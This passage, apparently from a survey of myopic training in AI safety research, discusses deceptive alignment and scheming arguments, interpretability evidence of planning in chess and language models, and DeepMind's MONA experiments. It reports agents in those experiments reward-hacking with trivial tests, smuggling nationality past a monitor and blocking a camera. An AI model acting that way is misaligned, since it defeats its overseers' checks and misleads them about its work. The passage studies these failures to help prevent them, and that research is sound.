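He also specified which parts of an imitator have to be myopic. Suppose the email model drafts ten emails and chooses one. The part that chooses must ignore long-term consequences, and so must any earlier part that decides which drafts reach it. But the model may contain a simulated Evan who weighs drafts of his own by their long-term consequences, as long as those drafts are only information about Evan and cannot themselves become the model's output. Hebbar warned that a real network might not keep the two kinds of draft separate.

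A myopic imitator can be a very short program under this scheme. A good world model must already contain a predictor of how a given person would respond, so the imitator only has to call it with the right person and situation. However, each wrong prediction makes the program longer, because it must store a correction to fit the training data perfectly.

Hebbar tentatively found that myopic imitators usually beat the alternatives he examined, including deceptive ones. One of the two leading imitators predicted the human. It seemed to have good properties but sometimes lost because it could not exploit a flaw in how training scored it. The other predicted the training set and generalised terribly in some cases.

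Suppose a clerk copied Evan's emails into the training file and always misspelled one supplier's name. A model that predicts what Evan wrote has to store a correction for each misspelling to match the file, while a model that predicts the file gets them right without any corrections. But once the company deploys the file-predicting model on a new negotiation, no such file exists, and its predictions of what one would contain could be almost anything, even if the model is myopic.

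Hebbar was confident that his assumptions did not fit current networks, which seem to work more by circuits and interpolation than by compact programs. His result is a reason to doubt that myopic imitators must be inefficient, but it is very weak evidence about what a real training run would produce.

### How short-sighted training could produce long-term goals

In 2023 an anonymous researcher collected six ways an AI might come to care about events after its training episode, even though training never rewarded it for those events. The example was an AI whose trainers reward it each day for the stamps it collected that day.

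The simplest way for training to produce a non-myopic agent is for the AI to learn a goal with no time limit. "Collect stamps" is shorter than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight", and during a single day the two lead to much the same behaviour. Similarly, Carlsmith pointed out that a model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether anyone solves it after the five minutes are up.

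Training discourages such goals when pursuing them lowers the model's reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges future mathematicians to solve the problem, it gets a bad score. Trainers can also set up such choices deliberately, for example by offering an agent fewer gold coins now in return for more later and penalising it when it accepts. Carlsmith expected this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might refuse the later coins for the sake of its long-term plans.

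The argument from missing time limits also applies less to Hubinger's agent than to the stamp collector, because an objective about the agent's own output doesn't need a time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model whose objective is to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer causes. The objective "Write what Evan would write" has the same form.

Imitation has its own risk, however, because a language model that plays Elon Musk running a business and never leaves the role will act on his long-term ambitions. Ngo had the same worry about a model that imitates HCH.

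Selection between training runs can also reward patience. Suppose 100 stamp collectors learn in parallel. Training updates each of them every 10 days, and every 50 days the developers replace the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. A collector that gives up stamps today to get more next week may do badly in its next update, but the developers are more likely to copy it. Engineers who try many training settings and keep the best one also select in this way, though the effect is probably much weaker.

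One commenter doubted that this would produce a collector that plans ahead, because selection might only preserve habits that happened to bring in stamps before. Another answered that a collector able to plan would adapt faster when circumstances changed, and would replace those that relied on habit. In a stable environment, the collectors that rely on habit might win, since habits often take less computation than planning.

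The catalogue also includes scores that contain a forecast, such as an overseer's approval. It also includes trades, where someone might offer the collector stamps today in return for a guaranteed payment tomorrow, giving it a reason to make sure it will have the money. The collector might also cooperate with earlier and later copies of itself, although myopic training would penalise this whenever it lowered the day's score.

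Hubinger describes the remaining way. Suppose the collector wants only blue stamps, so it passes up good red ones and scores badly. If it came to want blue stamps for all time, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training, to keep training from changing its goal. That would raise its score, so training might lengthen its horizon instead of correcting its preference for blue.

Training normally uses gradient descent, which changes a network in small steps that each improve its score. Carlsmith doubted that such steps would always lead from a short-term goal to a schemer's goal. An AI that collects blue stamps and cares about them for two days instead of one still has no reason to deceive anybody if it can't escape its trainers within two days. Similarly, he argued, a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family this week would not make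 him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith did not rule the path out, because intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable, as when people thought that eyes could not evolve.

Training could instead correct the collector by making it pursue whatever it thinks its trainers want. If the collector already understands the training process, it has a concept of that goal, and getting it to adopt the goal might take no bigger a change than lengthening its horizon. Hubinger thought lengthening the horizon was the easier change.

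### Counting the goals that would pass

Almost any long-term goal can lead a model to scheme, which is a worry for anyone hoping to train a myopic imitator. A model whose permanent goal is to make paperclips and one whose permanent goal is to make staples have the same reason to write excellent emails until training ends. A model that writes them without scheming needs a much more specific goal. According to the counting argument, training should find a schemer, other things being equal, because more schemers than non-schemers get high scores.

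Carlsmith did not accept this strict version, because training doesn't choose goals at random. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Even an enormous majority of scheming goals may not matter much. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that passes, and each step of training can rule out half of the candidates. A hundred extra steps could then make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith did find a vaguer version convincing. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

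In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They showed that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and their sums take 19,999 possible values. One experiment trained a network on 992 of these problems. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the remaining problems, so almost all such functions are useless. Yet networks trained this way learn to add numbers they have not seen.

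The bad solutions are also within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers to do well on the training examples and badly on others. They found many that were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these classifiers but reached one that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody shows that a raw count is a poor guide, but it doesn't support an estimate that low. A network that adds badly on new problems has failed to learn a simple pattern that would have helped it, whereas a schemer may have learned everything its trainers wanted it to know.

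One later commenter defended counting on these grounds. He argued that networks should generalise once we weight functions by simplicity, because many more parameter settings compute a simple function than a complicated one. The weighted count can still favour schemers, because a capable enough schemer gets the right answer whatever its goal is. Another commenter asked what counting adds if the simplicity weighting determines the result. He pointed to an agent that learned to run to the right end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin that always lay there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. But that agent did not know it was in training, so it could not have collected the coin merely to please its trainers.

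*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes systems with an explicit internal objective. Belrose and Pope doubted that such an objective would behave like a human desire. They described a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a second network rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searches through enough plans, it will find nonsense that the second network happens to rate well, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital to cancel operations. This is a good reason to doubt that a system with both foresight and an internal objective will always pursue that objective coherently over the long term. It is less reassuring about a system whose trainers have rewarded it for coherent plans over many months.

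*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) raised a different difficulty, that the result depends on what one counts. It illustrated this with Bertrand's paradox, in which one draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random.

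The proportion of agents that are myopic also depends on how we sort them, and we can't learn how training works by counting them. If we sort agents by how many steps ahead they care about, from 1 to 1,000, only one horizon in a thousand is myopic in the strict sense. If we sort them by whether their objective is about their own output or about the world, there are only two classes, and myopic imitators belong to one of them.

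A commenter replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works.

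### How much a simple goal is worth

Schemers may also have an advantage in simplicity, since training can give them whichever long-term goal is simplest. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?*, which summarises a later argument of Hubinger's, describes deceptive models as simpler than genuinely aligned ones but slower, because they have to work out when to behave. Developers could penalise slow models, but according to the summary this would probably reduce performance too much.

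Hebbar's finding that myopic imitators were usually simpler than deceptive models need not conflict with this. An aligned model in Hubinger's argument has to pursue a complicated goal of its own, whereas Hebbar's imitator only uses a prediction the network already makes. In 2023 Hubinger and others also suggested that a myopic objective, minimising error in predicting the next word, is about as simple as the simplest long-term goal. This made Hubinger more hopeful about models trained only on prediction. Carlsmith did not see why that objective should be much simpler than a goal of getting reward during the episode.

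He thought such differences were tiny in any case. A model that pretends to be honest still needs a concept of honesty, so the scheming goal saves only the capacity needed to turn that concept into a goal. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. It can give each a 50-bit label, so pointing to an average one takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model.

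On Hebbar's assumptions, the same 50 bits would make a goal about a quadrillion times less likely. The two disagree because Hebbar models training as drawing a program at random, with each extra bit halving the program's probability. Carlsmith thinks simplicity matters mainly because it frees parameters for other work that raises the score, and 50 parameters in a trillion would hardly affect the score. Some experiments support Hebbar's model, since they found that randomly initialised networks tend to compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. But those experiments used small networks and simple functions, and nobody has shown that the same rule applies to the goals of a large trained model.

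Carlsmith also noted that if training searched for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, which he found hard to believe. If goals that feature in training are easier to adopt, the goal the trainers intended should be easier to adopt too. He guessed that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do was substantially larger than any advantage of having a simpler goal.

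### The same behaviour from different motives

The order in which a model learns things may matter more than the length of its final program. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton argued that a model is very unlikely to develop either long-term goals or an understanding of its own situation while it is only learning to predict text. He also thought deception very unlikely if the model understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed. A language model could learn to predict accurately what Evan would write before any later training gives it goals. On this view, learning long-horizon reasoning early could make a myopic imitator easier to get, because the model could already predict Evan when the later training began.

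Goals can also change after training has shaped them. Carlsmith considered a model that starts with a mix of habits and impulses about gold coins, reflects on what it really wants, and decides it wants as many as possible over all time. Some people have come to care about the very distant future through such reflection. Many others reflect and still choose short-term goals, and Carlsmith suspected that researchers who care about the distant future overestimate how often reflection leads to long-term goals.

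More recent work has tried to predict an AI's motives from the behaviour that training selects. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* defends this approach as useful in the short to medium term, but concedes that it leaves out reflection. It also stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. *From Personas to Intentions* warns that if training improves a model's test results without changing its motives, the model may pass the tests and keep any harmful motives.

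The informative cases for the licence company are those in which Evan would make a mistake. The company could add a few negotiations to the training data where he offered a discount too early and lost the deal, much as moving the coin corrected the game-playing agent. A model that simply wants good contracts would leave out the discount, and training would correct it, while a model that wants something else in the long run and knows it is in training would include the discount.

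## Evidence of look-ahead inside networks trained on single steps

The licence company would learn something about what its model is aiming for from negotiations in which Evan makes a mistake. It would learn much less about how the model produces an email, and in particular whether the model works out what will happen months later. To find that out, researchers have to examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

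Researchers have looked for evidence of look-ahead inside networks that choose a chess move and networks that predict the next word of a text. During training, these networks are scored on one move or word at a time, so one might expect them to contain no information about later moves or words.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations. Suppose a probe predicts from the email model's activations in the third month whether the other firm will eventually sign the contract. This shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but the email model may not be using it. For example, the activations probably record how friendly the other firm's last email was, and friendly firms may sign more often. A powerful probe may also be computing the answer itself. To check for this, researchers train the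 same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights and measure how much worse it does.

In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and see what happens to the output. One kind, activation patching, starts with two similar inputs, such as a negotiation in which the other firm's board wants a quick deal and one in which it doesn't. Researchers run the network on both and copy a few activations from the second run into the first. If the email the network writes changes, the network was using something in those activations.

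This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the output depends on the information. But damage to many parts of a network can spoil its output, so researchers also need to show that similar changes elsewhere have less effect.

### How a chess network finds a sacrifice

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the policy network, with the search switched off. This network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. It has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where the network stores information.

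Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move, and without it White has given away a knight for nothing.

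For the patching experiment, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, since simple rules of thumb would probably miss why these changes mattered. They then copied Leela's activations on the changed board into its run on the original board, one square at a time.

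In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square that had been changed and the square of the first move, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. Leela's choice of first move therefore depended unusually heavily on a square that would matter only two moves later.

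Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the component's 4,095 other connections to zero together had much less effect.

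Other components follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook components from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. The network could still represent the rook's move, but it was harder for it to compute what the rook would do there. In puzzles with more than three moves, such blocking reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the components for other pieces had little effect.

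A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in the puzzles tested. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the puzzles were chosen to favour positions that are hard to solve with simple rules.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer puzzles. Cruz found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh, which seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. He also examined 609 puzzles with two lines of play that Leela rated about equally. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other, as expected if the network compares where the two lines lead.

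Cruz could not tell whether the network was truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The effects varied a lot with the pattern of squares that the pieces moved to, and some components mattered mainly when checkmate was near. The difference between planning and pattern matching matters most in unfamiliar positions, where stored patterns can fail just as a table of answers would.

### Where the scores came from

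Leela's network was trained on games played by an earlier version of Leela, which searched many continuations. The network learned to match how often that search had visited each possible move. It had to produce only one move, but the target for that move already reflected the continuations the search had explored. Its training signal was therefore much like that of the mining agent whose overseer scores each action by Q*.

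The resemblance is even closer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would take a single computer roughly 8,900 days. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict them. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the highest, so it is a one-step agent trained on approximate Q-values.

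The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, perhaps partly because people resign lost positions and programs don't. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at the setting that produced its training estimates. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have solved most of them by memorising the answers.

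The network could draw or even lose games it had been winning easily. Every forced win Stockfish found counted as a 100% chance of winning, so checkmate in three moves scored no better than checkmate in five. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could start on one winning plan and switch to another on its next turn. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked like near-certain wins.

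Unlike a human player who wanted to win, the one-step agent needed a separate reason to finish the game, because its scores did not reward finishing sooner. The email model would have a similar problem if its overseer gave the same score to every email that kept the contract within reach. It might continue negotiating for years without closing the deal.

Both chess projects fit the conservation law, since a searching engine supplied the foresight during training. They show that a network can learn to play very well from one-step scores that already contain forecasts, but not that scores without forecasts would teach the same skill. Ruoss and colleagues didn't test whether their network computes later moves internally. Jenner and colleagues thought it might, because its design and strength are similar to Leela's.

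### Finding the right move and playing another

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that Leela sometimes works out the winning move and then plays something else. The paper used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

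They then repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues used. The look-ahead was working normally, though its effects were somewhat smaller. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

The final layers seemed to push the network toward safe play. About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. With the same change, on an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution sometimes helped.

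The network's foresight therefore doesn't always determine its move, which slightly supports the idea that a system can understand the future without acting on that understanding. But this happens here because of a tendency that suits most chess positions, not because anyone gave the network a safe objective.

The result also makes it hard to describe Leela as pursuing any single goal. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. An agent trying to win and an agent trying to match the search would both have played that move, but Leela did not.

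### Why next-word training is not strictly myopic

Language models learn by predicting a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which store their activations at each position and can read them again at later positions. Training adds up the prediction errors over the whole text. An error at a late position can therefore change what the network learns to compute at an early one, even though the task looks very short-sighted.

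Let i be the position where a computation takes place and j the position of a prediction. The gradient, which tells training how to change the network's weights, is then

sum over all i, and all j ≥ i, of [ the effect of the computation at i on the error at j ]

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i train the network to prepare for later ones.

Suppose an email says, "The deposit is 20% of 2,400 dollars. We will pay it on Friday," and then gives the amount of the deposit. After reading "2,400", the network only needs to predict "dollars", but it could also calculate 480 and store it. If that improves the prediction of the amount two sentences later, training will reward the calculation.

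*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) argues that next-word training is not short-sighted in thought or values, because the network benefits from computing information about later text and training scores its accuracy over the whole sequence. The paper instead calls the training consequence-blind, because the network's predictions don't affect the text it learns from. For example, if the network wrongly predicts that Evan will offer a discount in an email, the email's next sentence is still the one he wrote.

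Unlike the assistant with the overly simple plan, a model in ordinary next-word training therefore can't gain by making later text easier to predict. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a model can gain this way when developers train it on AI-written text. It can also do so in reinforcement learning on whole answers, where it writes the text and a score for the finished answer rewards its earlier words.

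janus also claimed that a model will give up some accuracy on the next word to be more accurate later. In the discussion of *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a commenter asked whether this would still be true of a network with unlimited capacity. Another thought not, and that janus wasn't claiming it. A network that can store only so much at each position may have to choose between the word "dollars" and the number 480, but a big enough network can compute both.

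### Deliberate preparation and useful leftovers

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a network contains information about later words. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the present word. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the present word also happens to help with later ones. Calculating 480 early is pre-caching, while recognising that an email is about money is more like breadcrumbs, since it helps with the next word and many after it.

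To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some networks in the usual way and others with the j > i terms removed. The myopically trained networks could still read what they had stored at earlier positions, but training no longer adjusted what they stored to reduce errors at later positions. If a myopically trained network does worse, pre-caching must have been helping the ordinary one.

The first experiment used a made-up task that strongly rewards pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually just has to repeat the latest one. Occasionally it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. A small network has trouble applying the function to all ten at once, so the easiest approach is to apply it to each number as it arrives and save the result.

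In the hardest version, the network had to give the sum only 1% of the time, so a saved result had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The ordinary network learned to save the results anyway and had an error of 0.096. The myopically trained network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

Ordinary text produced a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters:

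| Version | Error | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Predicts only the next token, using activations that the ordinary model stored at earlier positions | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| Can't read earlier positions | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The probabilities in the last column are geometric averages calculated from the errors. Reading earlier positions lowered the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit. The third version shows that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's error on the present token by about 0.02, so the sacrifice janus described was tiny in this model.

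Wu and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The disadvantage of myopic training grew with model size, and they considered it no longer negligible for the largest. This suggests that strict myopia would reduce performance more in larger models, but 2.8 billion parameters is still small by current standards. They started from Pythia models that had already gone through ordinary training, because they didn't have enough text to train the larger ones from scratch. Part of the disadvantage may therefore come from having to change what the models had already learned. Both experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens, or a few sentences.

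Wu and colleagues suggested that myopically trained models might be safer or easier to understand, because everything they compute at a position serves the next token. Hubinger's agent doesn't need to be myopic in this sense, and can prepare a calculation for a later sentence as long as it doesn't choose its words to influence what happens in the world afterwards.

Even a model whose only objective is to predict the next token sometimes has to look further ahead. In the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a member of the research team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the example of asking what to call someone who studies the stars. To choose between "A" and "An", the model must already have at least partly predicted that the word after it will be "astronomer". The team found that Claude does make this prediction before choosing the article.

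### Rhymes that the model chooses in advance

Some of the clearest evidence of longer look-ahead in a language model comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers expected Claude to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end. Instead, they found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They found it using a second, easier-to-read network that approximately reproduces Claude's computations, then confirmed the result by changing the activity in Claude itself.

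When researchers suppressed the model's activity for "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to lead up to that word. They also inserted words from other poems, such as "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model wrote a new line ending with the inserted word 70% of the time. The change had an effect only when made at the line break.

This is much better evidence than a probe alone, since the planned word affects how the model builds the whole line. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes doesn't plan its rhymes or their method missed some plans. They also warned that their examples were successes, and that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. And Claude 3.5 Haiku's training included more than predicting text,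 so we can't be sure that next-word training alone taught it to plan rhymes.

Other models may not plan this way even when they contain the right information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for planned rhymes in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, three families of open-weight models. Using probes, they could detect information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. With probes alone, they might have concluded that all three families plan their rhymes.

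The task also affects how far ahead a model looks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's activations reveal about later tokens before it outputs the first one. On text generated by a formal grammar, the activations contained steadily less information about more distant tokens, which suggests that the model planned only a short way ahead. On a path-finding task, where a wrong first step can ruin the answer, the activations contained a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens. This happened with both ordinary next-token training and training to predict several tokens at once. Like a probe, this measurement can't show that the model uses the information.

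### Comparing an agent trained on long-run reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The agent was trained to maximise its total reward over many moves, unlike Leela's network or a next-word predictor.

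Bush and colleagues used probes to find concepts in the agent's activations that would be useful for planning. They tracked the agent's plans as they formed, and when they changed the plans, the agent's behaviour changed too. The plans first appeared at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute. The agent's method resembled a search along many paths at once, both forward from the present and backward from the goal.

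Both one-step training and training on long-run reward can produce networks in which representations of future moves affect the choice of the present one. Finding such look-ahead in an unfamiliar network therefore doesn't show that it was trained on long-run reward or that long-run success is its goal.

### Whether the network needs its look-ahead, and what for

Leela became less likely to find a sacrifice when Jenner and colleagues cut a connection, which shows that Leela relied on the connection but not that any equally strong network would need one like it. Leela was not retrained after the cut, and a network trained without the connection might have found another way to recognise the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues point to earlier research in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general method.

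The argument that a competitive agent *must* know about the future therefore still rests on the conservation law and the world-model theorems. The network studies show that training on single outputs can, in practice, produce such knowledge and that the network can use it. The look-ahead in these studies is short, at most seven chess moves or one line of verse, and a two-year negotiation would require much more.

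Finding out what a network values is harder still. Claude writes towards "rabbit", but an imitator of a human poet would do the same. Changing the email model's forecast of the other firm's next board meeting wouldn't show what the model values either, because the email could change whether the model is imitating Evan or pursuing the contract.

A more useful experiment would change the model's forecast of whether an email will win the contract, without changing its prediction of what Evan would write. A model that imitates Evan should then write the same email as before, while one that pursues the contract should write a different one. Researchers would have to find separate activations for the two predictions, which may be difficult because Evan usually tries to win the contract too.

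## Experiments that train or organise AI systems on short horizons

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) tests what an agent's horizon changes by training two agents on the same scores and letting only one learn from scores that arrive later. The researchers wanted to know whether a short horizon would stop an agent from learning to cheat in ways its overseer can't detect, and whether the agent would still be useful.

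### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

In situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected value of [ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

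Suppose the email model sends an odd remark about the weather that somehow leads to a signed contract six months later. Ordinary training would reinforce the remark because a reward followed it, but MONA would do so only if the overseer saw in advance why it would help.

The agent still works through the whole task during training. The training program then splits the record into single steps and trains the agent on each separately, so a later reward never changes how the agent values an earlier action. *MONA* proves that the agent has an incentive to control its present situation and scores, but not later situations or rewards. Like the one-step mining agent, it has no reason to build a road just to reach the score book. It may still try to make a bad action look good to the overseer at the current step.

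This is close to the separation Hubinger wanted between understanding the long run and pursuing it. But the proof covers only what the training objective rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might cheat over several steps for some other reason, such as a character it acquired earlier.

### Tests, loans and boxes

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program. A second language model scored the tests for correctness. The program's score was the share of the first model's tests it passed, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

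The model could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests. If the task is to count certain items in a list, it can test only the empty list and then write a program that always answers 0. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.7 and the program passes them all:

| Tests | Score for the tests, after weighting | Score for the program | Total |
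|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step using only the first column of scores, which favours thorough tests.

Across ten training runs with each method, ordinary training earned more observed reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The short horizon improved true performance because training over the longer one optimised a flawed score.

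Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned this result when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, in 2025. Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since they are correct and are also the shortest and easiest to write. Lindner replied that MONA at least doesn't push the agent towards them. He also thought that the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that ignored thoroughness, so the result may depend on an overseer with some sense of what good tests look like. Lindner considered such an overseer a fair model of a human one.

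The researchers also had to handicap Gemini, which was already so good at these problems that training would not have improved it. They told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

In the second experiment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality, but they built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitoring model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

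A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs with each method, MONA reached roughly this limit. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinarily trained agent was evidently breaking the rule by passing on the nationality in its summaries in a form that the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. That agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

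The third experiment used a grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. Its reward was 1 for each box that went in, minus 0.01 for each step. The task ended as soon as a camera detected a box falling in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole, for a reward of almost 2, by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, which gave 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. On this score, an agent that blocked the camera got slightly below 0, and one that pushed in only one box got almost 1.

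The approval was the expected reward of another agent, which the researchers had trained to push in only one box. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so the learning agent got no extra approval for blocking it. The researchers then varied how many steps ahead the learning agent optimised, from 1 to 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task properly, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

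When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, and at some range of horizons the agent still did the job without cheating. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example of such a range. He told Filan that the errors did much less damage than he had expected. But he considered random errors a fairly harmless kind, and thought an overseer with a consistent bias could be a bigger problem.

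To test whether MONA succeeded only because its agents never discovered the trick, the researchers applied it to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop.

### How much the overseer has to foresee

If the overseer's approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn after the agent's action, MONA's total score is Q*, and a one-step agent does as well as any far-sighted one. No real overseer can forecast that well, so the MONA paper also proves a result for an expert who can only predict the reward they would earn by taking over after the agent's next action. When that prediction is used as the approval, the MONA agent's expected reward is at least as high as the expert's from any starting point.

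Suppose the mining company's overseer would sell the ore at the mine for 3, but would know to collect 10 at the port if somebody had already built the road. An agent that imitates the overseer would sell at the mine, whereas a MONA agent would build the road, because the overseer forecasts 10 once the road is built. If the overseer didn't know that ore fetches more at the port, it would forecast 0 for the road, and the MONA agent would sell at the mine too. MONA can therefore find a good step that the overseer would not have taken, but only if the overseer can recognise its value.

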